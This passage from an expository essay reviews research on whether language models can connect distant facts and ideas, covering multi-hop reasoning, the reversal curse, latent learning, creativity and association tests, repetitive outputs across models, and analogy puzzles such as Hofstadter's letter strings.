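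Balesni and colleagues suggest that "Russ is married to Hay" trains the model to produce the word "Hay", while "Hay was born in Showing" trains it to recall the birthplace after reading "Hay". To answer without writing "Hay" down, the model has to look up the birthplace using the internal state that leads it to produce "Hay", and that state may be the wrong kind of cue. Writing the word down solves the problem because the model then reads "Hay" as it would any other word.

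Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, tested a similar idea. Suppose a model learns through fine-tuning that a woman is now a citizen of Japan. It can repeat this fact, but if asked who her country's head of state is, it may name that of her old country or answer "Japan". Shi took the internal state that the original model has when it processes "Japan" and inserted it at the words that describe her country. On one set of questions, this raised the accuracy of fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5, a model with 7 billion weights, from 21–28 per cent to about 55 per cent. Shi then changed the training so that fine-tuning itself produced the right internal state. On 213 two-hop questions, Qwen's accuracy rose from 30 to 71 per cent, compared with 54 per cent on equivalent questions about facts it had learned in its original training.

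This is good evidence that the model could already take the second step and that ordinary fine-tuning had stored the new fact in an unhelpful form. But the evidence comes from a single preprint on fairly small models, and the middle item was always something the model had already learned about, such as Japan.

Tests with real facts have a different weakness: a model may have seen the answer next to the question. Yang, Kassner and colleagues, in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model might link "Scarlett Johansson" to "United States" without working out that she was born in 1984. The same doubt applies to the question about the animal that spins webs, but Anthropic's swap of "spider" for "ant" suggests that Claude did use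 the middle step.

Newer open models can join two facts without writing out their reasoning, but not reliably. In *ImplicitHop*, Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026) asked models questions such as "In what year was the director of *Jaws* born?" with written reasoning switched off, using only questions for which the model could recall each separate fact. Working from memory, the models correctly answered 37 to 64 per cent of questions that required joining two facts, and at most 12 per cent of those that required four. When the researchers put the facts in the prompt, with invented names and sixteen misleading sets of similar facts, the models joined two facts correctly 100 per cent of the time and three at least 94 per cent of the time.

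People also fail to connect things they know, and some of the remote-association results suggest they often do. But the language model experiments included no people, so they don't show how often someone who had learned the same facts would miss the same connections.

### Inferring what no document states

Training alone can also connect scattered facts. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), Treutlein and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on thousands of statements of the distance or direction between real cities and places with names such as "City 50337". They left out real cities within 2,000 kilometres and added some error to the distances, so that no single statement revealed a place's identity. When they asked what City 50337 was, which country it was in or what people ate there, GPT-3.5 could often identify it as Paris. It did this with no examples in its context window and without writing out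 any intermediate steps.

It also learned from individual coin flips whether the coin was biased, and could write down a mathematical function after seeing only pairs of inputs and outputs. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on the tasks both attempted. The researchers still call the ability unreliable, because the models failed to learn some functions and smaller models struggled with complex patterns.

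A model can work out from thousands of distances that City 50337 is Paris, yet the reversal curse means it can't turn one sentence around. The difference probably lies in what training rewards. GPT-3.5 already encodes roughly how far Paris is from other cities, so treating City 50337 as Paris improves thousands of predictions at once. Storing "A is B" backwards improves no prediction unless the training text also contains the fact in reverse. Treutlein and colleagues also think that the models learn the hidden fact during training, not when someone asks about it.

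In these experiments, GPT-3.5 did worse when the researchers put up to 200 of the training examples in its prompt than when they fine-tuned it. The comparison was partly unfair, because fine-tuning used thousands of examples and the researchers did not let the model write out its reasoning about the examples in the prompt. The experiments still show that a model can learn a conclusion from separate documents when none of them contains it, provided that the conclusion helps with the training task.

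### Experience that becomes useful later

People notice many things that are of no use to them at the time. In experiments that Blodgett and Tolman made famous, rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty explored a maze and ignored the food and water. When they later returned hungry or thirsty, they ran straight to what they needed. Psychologists call this latent learning. Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025), in *Latent learning*, argue that machine learning systems mostly lack this ability, and that the reversal curse is one example of that failure.

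The researchers recreated the maze experiment with simulated agents. Each maze contained twenty objects, and the agents practised finding fifteen of them. They often passed the other five but never had to go to them. When later sent to these five, the agents did much worse than on the fifteen they had practised finding.

A simpler experiment used codebooks that each matched forty symbols with other symbols. A small transformer learned to recite a codebook, and could encode a message if the codebook was in its context window. But when it had to work from memory, it almost always failed to encode symbols it had never encoded with that codebook before, even though it could recite what they stood for.

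The researchers then placed a relevant earlier experience in the context window, usually with several irrelevant ones. This nearly solved the problem for codebooks and reversed facts. It also helped in the mazes, but performance there remained well below that for practised objects. The transformer had to learn to use these experiences from training examples in which the answer depended on something earlier in the same text. Without such examples, it scored only about 12 per cent on reversed facts and 6 per cent on codebooks, even when the relevant experience was in the context window.

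Lampinen and colleagues compare this arrangement with the human brain, where the hippocampus quickly stores particular experiences and the cortex slowly learns general patterns. In some studies, damage to the hippocampus and the surrounding region impaired latent learning. The comparison is useful, but the researchers made sure that the right memory was among those they supplied. In Hobbes's example, finding the right memory was the difficult part, since a conversation about the civil war has no obvious connection to a Roman penny.

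### A model that daydreams

A system that retrieves memories usually needs a question to start the search. In *LLM Daydreaming* (2025), Gwern considers what might happen without one. He was responding to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who had asked why language models that knew so much seemed to have made no major discoveries. Gwern suggests it is because the models don't keep learning while people use them and don't think in the background between questions.

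Gwern compares models' lack of learning to anterograde amnesia, which prevents people from forming new lasting memories, and says he knows of no one with the condition who produced a major new idea. This is weak evidence, since few people have the condition and few people in general produce major new ideas. For background thought, he points to ideas that arrive unprompted and connects them with the default mode network and incubation. Experiments on incubation support this only weakly. He says he doesn't know how the brain produces such ideas, and offers his proposal as an illustration of what an answer might look like.

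The proposal is a loop with four steps:

1. Pick two stored facts or concepts at random.
2. Ask a language model to find a connection between them that isn't obvious, such as an analogy, a hypothesis or a solution that one field could borrow from the other.
3. Ask a second model, acting as a critic, to score the result for novelty, coherence and usefulness.
4. Store the best results, so that the loop can combine them with other ideas later.

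The loop relies on good ideas being easier to recognise than to produce, just as getting a pun is easier than making one. It also relies on the critic being right, because the loop will store and build on any appealing but wrong idea that the critic accepts.

Most pairs produce nothing useful, so the loop would need a lot of computation. A million concepts give 1,000,000 × 999,999 ÷ 2 pairs, or about 500 billion. At a thousand pairs a second, it would take nearly sixteen years to try each pair once. Every idea the loop stores adds about a million more pairs. There would be about 167 quadrillion groups of three, but Gwern thinks pairs may be enough, because the loop can store a useful pair as a new idea and then combine it with a third.

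In practice, a loop would try only a sample of the pairs. Gwern guesses that daydreaming might cost, at most, roughly twenty times as much as the ordinary work. He says he based this on the human example but shows no calculation, and he also says that a good solution might cost a hundred times as much per task.

The obvious way to reduce the computation is to choose pairs selectively instead of at random. Human association is already selective, since "cottage", "Swiss" and "cake" bring to mind only a few of the words a person knows. But Gwern warns that the most valuable pairs may be the ones that seem least related, and a loop that favoured related ideas would miss them.

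### What such systems have achieved

In *Practical notes on getting LLMs to generate new ideas*, Goedecke describes building a version of Gwern's loop with several models from 2025. Given two random ideas, the models tended to find vague connections, such as touch screens that "leverage the networked nature of mycelium", without sensibly explaining how these would work. He got better results when he limited the ideas to mechanisms and gave the system a specific problem to solve. When asked for random facts, a model kept returning the same small set, so he collected lists of facts by hand. The system eventually produced a few ideas that were new to him and seemed promising. He did not measure how often this happened or test whether the ideas worked.

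*ReMIND* (2026) describes a more elaborate system, in which one module produces unusual combinations, another judges them and a third turns the best into a coherent result. Only some of the runs produced good ideas. Gwern would expect a low success rate, so the important figure would be the cost of each good idea compared with the cost of getting one by asking a model for ideas many times.

Useful background thought evidently also takes more than a continuous stream of words. In *Interrupting the Loop* (2026), researchers made models that had only learned to predict text continue from their own output without stopping. The text degenerated within a few hundred tokens and did not recover. When the researchers changed the subject at intervals, the text was rated higher for surprise and connection.

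Zahn, Evans and Eagleman (2026) make the most ambitious claims. In *Discovery by Dreaming*, they conclude that combining memories from different fields is a way to make discoveries. One of their systems gives a language model stored facts from two scientific fields and prompts it to find connections. Judges accepted the connections as genuine for all five real pairs of fields, but for at most one of five scrambled pairs. This is encouraging, but ten pairs is a very small sample.

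Their other system fine-tunes a model on reworked versions of material it has already seen. This raised the scores of a model with 8 billion weights by 5.6 percentage points in one setting, but made no reliable difference to models with 70 and 72 billion. The test was also a poor measure of discovery. For example, one item required only a helpful reply to a user who had said "hi".

Zahn and colleagues also report on "Sleep", a method that Behrouz and colleagues developed to help models keep learning. The model absorbs new text into its weights, then practises on exercises it writes itself, a stage its designers call dreaming. When tested on what it had learned from new passages, the model scored 46.2 per cent with the full method, 36.2 per cent without the practice stage, and 31.9 per cent before any of this training. Mixing in material from randomly chosen parts of the model accounted for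 only 1.5 points of the gain. The experiment is therefore much stronger evidence that practice helps a model learn new facts than that random combination produces ideas.

### Which limits are built in?

The reversal curse comes mostly from training. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, a model with a different training objective, reached about 80 per cent on a reversal task where Llama scored zero. Changing how Llama was fine-tuned raised its score by about 70 points. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, greatly improved models' performance by training them on text both forwards and reversed, with names kept intact. But Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, found signs that models trained to work in both directions store two separate links rather than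 a single fact they can use either way.

Silent reasoning depends partly on architecture. Because a transformer's layers run in one direction, the model has to find John Lennon in one layer before it can look up his wife in a later one. Balesni and colleagues tried to arrange this by training the lower layers on the facts needed first and the higher layers on the facts needed next. It didn't help, so the order of the layers can't be the whole explanation.

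In *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, Zhang and Chen (2026) changed the architecture instead. Using artificial text, they tested models on two-hop questions whose middle item had never appeared in a two-hop training example. A standard transformer and one that ran its layers more than once both answered almost none of them correctly. Zhang and Chen then built transformers that converted the middle item back into the form in which they receive words before running the layers again. Two of the three versions answered almost every question correctly when trained only to predict answers. When a model of this kind was trained to predict every word, as language models normally are, its accuracy rose and then fell, partly undoing the benefit of the new architecture.

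Longer chains are a harder problem to fix, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers and each step uses some of them. Putting the facts in the prompt doesn't remove this limit. When Detkov and colleagues made models join six facts from the prompt without writing anything down, accuracy fell to between 4 and 29 per cent. They also gave models a random network as a list of connected points. The three leading models almost always named a point next to the starting point, but named one exactly two steps away only 9 to 40 per cent of the time.

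Writing out the steps gets around the limit, because every word the model writes passes through all the layers again. A reasoning model has much less trouble with long chains than these scores suggest, as long as it recalls the right facts along the way. The steps may not need to be written in full sentences. *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States* (2026) describes a way of training models to reason internally. On two-hop questions, this did almost as well as written steps and took less time.

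Fixed weights and the lack of background thought come from how companies run their models. Engineers can update a model's weights while people are using it, or keep it running between questions, if they are willing to pay for it. But updating the weights alone would not be enough, since a model can learn to repeat a fact without being able to use it. A large store of memories would not be enough either unless the model could retrieve the relevant one. Lampinen and colleagues supplied the right memory, and Goedecke chose both the facts and the problem. None of these experiments tested whether a model would bring up the thirty pence during a conversation about the king if nobody had mentioned Christ or money.

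## How do machines score on tests of association and originality?

Hobbes's speaker mentioned the Roman penny without being asked for a distant idea. Standard tests of association are easier in this respect, because test-takers are told to look for one. Language models now do better than the average person on most of these tests. But they also tend to give the same original answers repeatedly, which the score for a single answer doesn't show. Researchers also disagree about what the scores mean for a machine.

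### Three common tests

The Remote Associates Test consists of items such as "cottage, Swiss, cake". In the Alternative Uses Task, people list unusual uses for an everyday object such as a rope, and judges or a program rate how original the uses are.

In the Divergent Association Task, people name ten nouns that are as different from one another as possible. A program finds an embedding for each word and measures the distance between two words as 1 minus the cosine of the angle between their embeddings. The score is the average distance over all pairs, multiplied by 100. The table shows two short lists with invented distances.

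| List | First and second word | First and third word | Second and third word | Average | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat, dog, hammer | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.63 | 63 |
| cat, justice, hammer | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 85 |

Researchers usually score the first seven valid words, which make 21 pairs. Each word belongs to six of them, so one careless choice lowers the score a lot. Most scores fall between 50 and 100.

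The embeddings usually come from GloVe, a program that positions words according to how often they occur near each other in a huge collection of web text. A high score therefore means that someone named words that rarely occur together, not that they found a connection between them. The test doesn't require people to link a cat to justice, as Hobbes's speaker had to link the war to the coin. It measures how well people avoid the usual associations, which is only part of associative thought.

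### Better than the average person

In *Divergent creativity in humans and large language models*, Bellemare-Pepin, Lespinasse and colleagues (2026) compared models with 100,000 English-speaking people who had taken the Divergent Association Task online. They asked each model for 500 lists, each in a new conversation. GPT-4 scored higher than the human average, and Google's Gemini Pro scored about the same as it. GPT-4-turbo, a later version, scored lower than GPT-4. In a wider set of models released up to June 2025, several beat the human average, but none reached the average for the top half of people.

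The researchers see this as a persistent gap between machines and the most creative people. But the comparison favours people, because it sets the highest-scoring human lists against all of a model's lists. Keeping only the better half of a model's lists would raise its average too. When the researchers made GPT-4's choice of words more random, its average rose to 85.6, which was higher than 72 per cent of human scores, including more than two-fifths of those in the top half.

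In an earlier study, *Probing the "Creativity" of Large Language Models*, Chen and Ding (2023) reported an even better result for GPT-4, which outperformed 96 per cent of people. They had it choose the most probable word at every step, with no randomness, and compared it with a different group of people than the later study did.

Engineers control the randomness in a language model's choice of words with a setting called temperature. At temperature T, the program raises the probability of each possible next word to the power 1/T, then rescales the results so they add up to 1.

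| Temperature | ocean | microscope | lichen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 78% | 20% | 2% |
| 1 | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| 1.5 | 52% | 33% | 16% |

A higher temperature makes a model more likely to choose improbable words. In Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues' study, it raised GPT-4's scores and made the model repeat itself less. Chen and Ding found that randomness helped other models but not GPT-4, and that it made their results less stable. Part of the benefit may have little to do with thinking, since an improbable word will often be far in meaning from the rest of the list even if it was picked by chance.

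Scores also depend on the instructions. GPT-4 scored higher when Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues told it to vary the origins of its words, and lower when they told it to use opposites. Opposites such as "light" and "darkness" occur in similar contexts, so their embeddings are close together. Models did much worse when asked simply for "a list of 10 words" than when given the full instructions, so they were evidently responding to the request for different words and not just listing nouns.

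Newer and larger models do not score much higher on this test than older and smaller ones. Zhuo, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Language Models Show Diminishing Returns in Divergent Creativity*, tested 35 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with between 14 million and 2.4 trillion weights. On average, a tenfold increase in size raised a model's score by about 1.5 points, and the gain shrank as models grew. Scores in the comparison group of 26,585 people had a standard deviation of 6.6 points, so the gain is small compared with the ordinary differences between people. The sizes of the OpenAI and Anthropic models were estimates, because the companies don't publish them, but the pattern remained when the researchers left those models out.

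How far models lead the average person also depends on which people they are compared with. Schapiro, Gladstone and colleagues (2026), in *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?*, report an average of 81.1 for models and 78.4 for people. But the people in Zhuo and colleagues' study averaged 80.9, which would nearly eliminate the lead. Small differences in scoring may account for some of the difference between the two human averages.

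Results on the Alternative Uses Task also tend to favour machines. Hubert, Awa and Zabelina (2024), in *The current state of artificial intelligence generative language models is more creative*, compared GPT-4 with 151 people and found its answers more original and detailed, even after accounting for the number of answers. In 2023, Mika Koivisto and Simone Grassini found that the uses chatbots suggested were better on average, mainly because people suggested more poor ones, but that the best human ideas matched or beat the chatbots'.

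Huang and colleagues reviewed research up to June 2026 and found that models beat the human average in most independent comparisons, by between 0.5 and 2.6 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the lower figure puts the average model ahead of 69 per cent of people and the higher one ahead of more than 99 per cent. This range suggests that the size of the advantage depends heavily on how researchers run and score the test. *Are Semantic Networks Associated with Idea Originality in Artificial Creativity?* (2026) also attributes the conflicting results of earlier studies to differences in method, and describes comparing machines with people in general as too simple. Its experiment separates more creative people from less creative ones.

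### Connecting two distant things

Critics such as Fokas are more interested in whether machines can connect distant ideas than in whether they can list unrelated words. The Remote Associates Test requires such a connection, but scores on it are weak evidence of creativity in particular. Schapiro, Gladstone and colleagues found that models with higher scores were also better at creative writing, with correlations between 0.44 and 0.62. When the researchers controlled for general ability, as measured by a difficult multiple-choice exam, the correlations fell to between 0.08 and 0.28 and were no longer significant. Each item on the test also has only one right answer, and the item "cottage, Swiss, cake" has appeared in print many times with its solution.

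An open-ended test called Kombine avoids this problem. In *Measuring Combinatorial Creativity in Large Language Models and Humans* (2025, since revised), Schapiro, Jagadish and colleagues picked random pairs of well-known things from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and asked for a chain of true statements linking one to the other. Claude Opus 5 linked radio to the Milky Way in four steps. Radio stations played the song "Vincent", the song is a tribute to Vincent van Gogh, van Gogh painted *The Starry Night*, and the painting's swirls depict the Milky Way.

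The researchers tested 35 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, and 75 people recruited online. On average, models produced a chain in which every step was true in 59 per cent of attempts, compared with 22 per cent for people. Another task was to blend the two things into a new idea, which first required an abstract description that fitted both. Models found such a description 43 per cent of the time and people 13 per cent.

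This is the clearest recent evidence that machines can make remote associations on request, but it probably exaggerates their advantage. The chains require a great deal of factual knowledge, and the models were trained on far more text than any of the 75 people has read. Items that people skipped counted as zero. Claude Haiku 4.5, itself a language model, decided whether each statement was true. A panel of three models judged the blends, and when the panel was unanimous, human judges agreed with it only about 75 per cent of the time. The researchers also point out that scientists and artists might do better than people recruited online.

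The models' main difficulty was finding what two distant things have in common. When they found a valid description of both, they built a coherent idea from it 97 per cent of the time. Asked to blend photosynthesis with bread, Claude Fable 5.1 described a porous carbohydrate matrix with air pockets made by living gas exchange. This suits bread, but the air spaces in a leaf don't form that way. Claude Opus 4.6 found a description that fitted both, in which something activates an inert substance and turns it into a structured product rich in energy.

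People and models also drew on different material. Models more often named people and places, such as Galileo and London, and linked them through writing, inventing or studying. People more often used everyday objects, conditions and qualities, and linked them through movement, as when one thing leads to another. In *MM-OPERA* (2025), Zimeng Huang and colleagues extended open-ended association tests to pictures. They asked models that can process images to explain a link between two pictures that seem unrelated.

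### How machines' associations are organised

In the *LLM World of Words*, Katherine Abramski and colleagues (2025) gave three language models nearly 12,000 cue words from a large collection of human associations and built semantic networks from the replies. They then simulated priming on these networks to check that activation from one word reached related words more strongly than unrelated ones. The networks summarise the associations that models give when asked. They don't map the models' weights, and a model may solve a problem using links that it never gives as associations.

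Researchers can also study the order in which ideas come. Someone listing uses for a brick may explore one kind of use thoroughly, such as things to build, or may jump from building to painting to exercise. *Characterising the Creative Process in Humans and Large Language Models* (2024) calls the first approach persistent and the second flexible. People did about equally well with either approach. Models leaned towards one or the other depending on the task, and those that jumped more scored higher. Jumping between kinds of use is a modest form of flexibility, since the task already calls for variety and doesn't require noticing that an approach has failed.

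### The same ideas again and again

Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues found that GPT-4-turbo put "ocean" in more than 90 per cent of its word lists. GPT-4 used "microscope" in 70 per cent and "elephant" in 60 per cent. The most common word in people's lists was "car", which appeared in 1.4 per cent of them.

Later models do the same. GPT-5.4 had the highest score in Schapiro, Gladstone and colleagues' study, but 39 of its 40 lists contained the word "quasar". The researchers compare it to a type of person Mednick described, whose first associations are strong and fixed but happen to differ from everyone else's. Such a person seems original at first but gives the same answers when asked again.

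This comparison is a little unfair to the models because they wrote each list in a separate conversation, without access to their earlier ones. A person who took the test forty times would remember some of the words and try to avoid them. A model may also produce more variety if asked for forty different lists in one conversation. But a lack of memory can't explain why different models give similar answers. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Liwei Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, fifty times each. Most of the answers were versions of "time is a river", and a smaller group compared time to a weaver.

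In *We're Different, We're the Same*, Emily Wenger and Yoed Kenett (2025) compared people with a broad range of models on the Alternative Uses Task, the Divergent Association Task and a test of free association. Different models' answers resembled one another much more than different people's answers did, even after the researchers allowed for differences in how the answers were written.

The Kombine study found the same tendency among newer models. Schapiro, Jagadish and colleagues compared 2,070 of the models' ideas and found that about one in five shared at least two properties with another model's idea for the same pair of concepts. For example, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.7 Flash both combined opera with documentary film by taking melodies from recorded speech. The rate of overlap depended heavily on the task, at 37 per cent for blends but only 3 per cent for ideas based on analogies.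 Models from the same company were also more than twice as likely to overlap as models from different companies.

A person who wants one good idea may not care whether a model gives other people the same one. The repetition matters much more to a research group running a thousand copies of a model hoping to find something new, because many of the copies will explore the same few possibilities.

### Why models repeat themselves

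Models learn from much the same text, which probably explains some of the overlap. The later training that teaches them to follow instructions also seems to contribute. Schapiro, Gladstone and colleagues compared five models before and after this training. It raised their average score on the Divergent Association Task from 77.4 to 81.4, but the number of different words in 40 lists fell from 296 to 97. On the questions from *Artificial Hivemind*, models with greater general ability also tended to give less varied answers (r = −0.59).

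Jiayi Zhang and colleagues (2025) suggest a mechanism in *Verbalized Sampling*. The people who compare models' answers during training tend to prefer text that feels familiar. Suppose a model has four equally good answers, with probabilities of 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent. If raters slightly favour the more typical ones, training in effect raises each probability to some power greater than 1 and rescales the results to total 100 per cent. With a power of 4, the probabilities become roughly 72, 23, 5 and 0.3 per cent, so the model gives the last three answers less often even though they are as good as the first.

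This is the same calculation as lowering the temperature to 0.25, so in this simple case raising the temperature again would restore the lost variety. It is less clear whether that works in practice. Schapiro, Gladstone and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet 4.6 put "justice" in all 40 of its lists even at a temperature of 2. But Zhuo and colleagues give 1 as the highest temperature available for Claude, so the setting may have had no effect.

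Zhang and colleagues asked a model for several answers at once, each with its probability. The resulting creative writing was 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied as when they asked for a single answer. The method requires no new training, which suggests that the model still contains less common ideas that ordinary requests don't bring out.

Vaishnavh Nagarajan and colleagues (2025) traced part of the problem to next-word prediction. In *Roll the dice & look before you leap*, they trained small models on artificial puzzles that loosely imitate creative tasks. In one, a hidden family tree connects parents and children, and the model has to name two siblings followed by their parent, in a combination absent from its training data. The sensible method is to choose a parent first and then two of its children. But a model trained to predict one word at a time is given both children before it has to predict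 the parent, so it can get the parent right without learning to plan. Models trained to predict several words together produced more new combinations.

The researchers also tried adding randomness at the beginning instead of at each word. They put a meaningless random string before every training example, then used a new string each time they wanted a new answer. This worked as well as raising the temperature, and sometimes better. Perhaps the string lets a model develop a single random idea, whereas temperature adds randomness to every word. The method may also help large language models, but these results don't show that it does, because the puzzles are far simpler than writing a story or forming a hypothesis.

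### When people work with a machine

If machines have good ideas but people have more varied ones, the two might do best together. In *Creative or Uncreative Partner*, Lai, Luchini and colleagues at Penn State (2026) tested this by randomly assigning people to work with another person (68 pairs) or with GPT-4o (72 pairs). Each pair did the Alternative Uses Task and wrote short stories, with the partners taking turns to respond first.

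The pairs with GPT-4o seemed to have an advantage, but the researchers attribute it mainly to the length of the model's answers. Working with the model did not make ideas more original or more varied than working with a person. People's own answers were also less creative when their partner was GPT-4o, whereas human partners became more helpful to each other as the session went on. The researchers registered their plan in advance, so they are less likely to have picked out a convenient result. But GPT-4o dates from 2024, and the experiment tested only partners taking turns, not other ways of using a model, such as asking it for fifty ideas and developing the best one.

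Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser (2024) gave some writers ideas from GPT-4 for a very short story. Readers rated these stories as more creative than those written without this help, and the least creative writers benefited most. But the stories written with help were also more similar to each other.

### Do the scores mean the same for machines?

Psychologists designed these tests for people who have not seen the answers. The instructions for the Divergent Association Task are on a public website, and Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether the models' training data included them. Haase, Hanel and Pokutta (2025), in *Has the Creativity of Large-Language Models peaked?*, gave the same rules in a prompt that named the test and in one that didn't. Leaving out the name isn't enough, because a model trained on the instructions could still identify the test from its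 rules.

Prior exposure matters more because the test is easy to beat by mechanical means. Schapiro, Gladstone and colleagues wrote a simple program that chooses each word by its distance from those already on the list. It scored 94.1, far above the averages for both people and models. Few people would call this program creative, since it only looks up the distances that the test measures. Language models have no direct access to these distances, so their scores are more impressive than the program's. But a model could have memorised a list of distant words or learned a similar shortcut.

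The test also doesn't measure usefulness. Nakajima, Zuiderveld and Pezzelle (2026) made this point in *Beyond Divergent Creativity* by comparing models with a program that picks random dictionary words. They proposed a version in which every word must also be relevant to a cue. For "rock", a model might answer "guitar", "geology" and "cradle", which all relate to the cue but have little to do with one another. Smaller models often seemed the most creative on this version, while more advanced ones gave more appropriate but less novel words. The researchers suspect that training and alignment push models towards safe answers, which fits the evidence on repetition.

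A test can still be useful if it predicts something we care about. In people, the evidence that these tests do so is indirect and rather weak. Scores on the Divergent Association Task correlate with scores on the Alternative Uses Task at 0.32 to 0.51. In the analyses that Schapiro, Gladstone and colleagues cite, Alternative Uses scores correlate with people's reported creative achievements at only about 0.17 to 0.22, so they account for about 3 to 5 per cent of the variation in achievement.

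For models, the Divergent Association Task was a better guide to creative writing. It correlated with three measures of creative writing at between 0.49 and 0.76, and the relationship remained significant after the researchers controlled for general ability. One of the writing measures is so closely tied to general ability (r = 0.87) that even a test that predicted it perfectly could correlate at no more than 0.49 with the part general ability doesn't explain. But none of the tests predicted how varied a model's answers would be, even though the Divergent Association Task requires ten different words. Psychologists expect people who can make one distant association to be able to make many, so we can't assume that a high score means the same thing in a model as in a person.

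The measures of writing also have a weakness, because other language models judged two of the three. Automatic measures can also disagree with each other. In Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues' study, human film synopses covered a wider range of meanings than GPT-4's, but the models' synopses scored higher on a measure of how little the text repeats itself. The researchers also cite work in which stories by language models passed a test of creative writing three to ten times less often than stories by professional writers.

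Some people think that scoring finished answers leaves out something important about how they were produced. Keith Holyoak, a psychologist and poet, studies how poems connect ideas. The title of his book *The Spider's Thread* (2019) comes from a poem in which Walt Whitman watches a spider throw thread after thread into empty space, then tells his soul that it does the same, until a thread catches somewhere. A program could measure the distance between "spider" and "soul", but this would not explain why the comparison is moving. Holyoak links the force of such poems to the experience behind them, and doubts that a machine with no inner life could write authentic poetry, however good its verse looked.

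This argument is about how a poem comes to exist. It doesn't predict that readers will notice a difference, so a test of finished poems can neither confirm nor refute it. In 2024, Brian Porter and Edouard Machery showed people poems by famous poets and imitations by GPT-3.5. The readers, most of whom knew little about poetry, were slightly worse than chance at telling the two apart, and on average they rated the imitations more highly. Porter and Machery think that the machine's poems were simpler and easier to understand, and that readers mistook the difficulty of the human poems for a machine's incoherence. Expert readers might well have reacted differently.

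## Can machines draw analogies in unfamiliar material?

Whitman compares his soul to a spider, and the two are alike only in what they do. Understanding this analogy therefore takes more than knowing which words tend to go with "spider."

Analogy is therefore a stricter test than association, and a strong association can produce the wrong answer. *Can large language models generalize analogy solving like children can?* (Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues, 2024) gives the example "dog is to doghouse as chicken is to what?" Young children sometimes say "egg", which is associated with "chicken", instead of "chicken coop", which is related to "chicken" as "doghouse" is to "dog".

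Association alone can produce the right answer to an analogy question. Someone who completes "*Persuasion* is to Jane Austen as *1984* is to" with "George Orwell" may have noticed that the first pair is a book and its author, or may just have thought of Orwell on reading "*1984*". To rule this out, researchers need material in which no familiar link supplies the answer.

### What does xyz become?

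Hofstadter invented a kind of letter-string puzzle that comes close to this. If abc becomes abd, what does ijk become? Most people answer ijl, because they see the change as replacing the last letter with the next one in the alphabet. The same question about xyz is harder, since no letter follows z.

| Answer | How it reads the change from abc to abd |
|---|---|
| xya | Replace the last letter with the next one, and start the alphabet again after z |
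| xy | Replace the last letter with the next one, and leave a gap because nothing follows z |
| xyd | Replace the last letter with d |
| xyz | Replace c with d, which changes nothing because xyz has no c |
| wyz | Treat xyz as a mirror image of abc, and replace the first letter with the one before it |

All of these answers are defensible, but not equally good. The answer xyd copies the letter d and ignores that d comes after c. The answer wyz keeps much more of the pattern. Read from the left, abc starts at the beginning of the alphabet and runs forwards, while xyz, read from the right, starts at the end and runs backwards. If a corresponds to z, then c corresponds to x, and moving forwards corresponds to moving backwards. So if c becomes d, x becomes w.

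Copycat, the program that Hofstadter and Mitchell built in the 1980s, can find this answer. It has a small semantic network of concepts such as "leftmost", "rightmost", "successor", "predecessor" and "opposite". Activation spreads through the network, and the distances between concepts change as the program runs. When "opposite" becomes active, "leftmost" and "rightmost" move closer together, and the program becomes more likely to substitute one for the other. Hofstadter and Mitchell called such a substitution a slippage.

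Copycat runs many small pieces of code that each detect or build one thing. One might detect that b follows a. Copycat chooses among them partly at random, so it explores several readings of a puzzle at once and gives more effort to the promising ones. A number called temperature measures how incoherent the current reading is. As in a language model, a higher temperature means more random choices, but Copycat adjusts its own temperature as it runs.

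With xyz, Copycat usually begins with the rule "replace the rightmost letter with its successor". Its alphabet does not start again after z, so the rule fails. The failure raises the temperature and makes the program focus more on z. It may then link z, the last letter of the alphabet, to a, the first, which activates the concept "opposite". "Rightmost" can now slip to "leftmost" and "successor" to "predecessor", and the program answers wyz. It gives xyd much more often, but its temperature tends to be lower when it reaches wyz, which indicates a more coherent reading.

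When the program meets an obstacle, it reinterprets the whole problem, which is flexibility on a very small scale. But Hofstadter and Mitchell chose its concepts and decided which could replace which others. Dreyfus had objected to the same kind of help in the logic program. Nobody gives a language model a list of concepts for letter puzzles, so its answers are a better test of whether a machine can find the relevant relation by itself.

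### GPT-3 against students

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, compared GPT-3 with students at the University of California, Los Angeles. They gave 57 students letter puzzles, including some in which the second string had a different form from the first. For example, if abcd becomes abce, iijjkkll should become iijjkkmm.

In one test, GPT-3's odds of a correct answer were 1.76 times the students' odds. If the students had been right half the time, GPT-3 would have been right about 64 per cent of the time. The model and the students also tended to struggle with the same kinds of puzzle (r = 0.7). In another test, GPT-3 again did better than 40 students at filling in the missing entry in a grid of digits. The researchers invented the grid puzzles for the study, so GPT-3 could not have memorised the answers.

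The students did better than GPT-3 with stories. They read one story and chose which of two others had the same pattern of causes. When the stories were about different people and things, GPT-3's choices were not reliably better than chance, although GPT-4 did better in a preliminary test.

Webb and colleagues also tried a well-known problem about a doctor who wants to destroy a tumour with radiation. A ray strong enough to destroy it would damage the healthy tissue in its path. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions. People rarely think of this on their own, but more do after reading about a general who splits his army into small groups because a large force would set off the mines on any one road.

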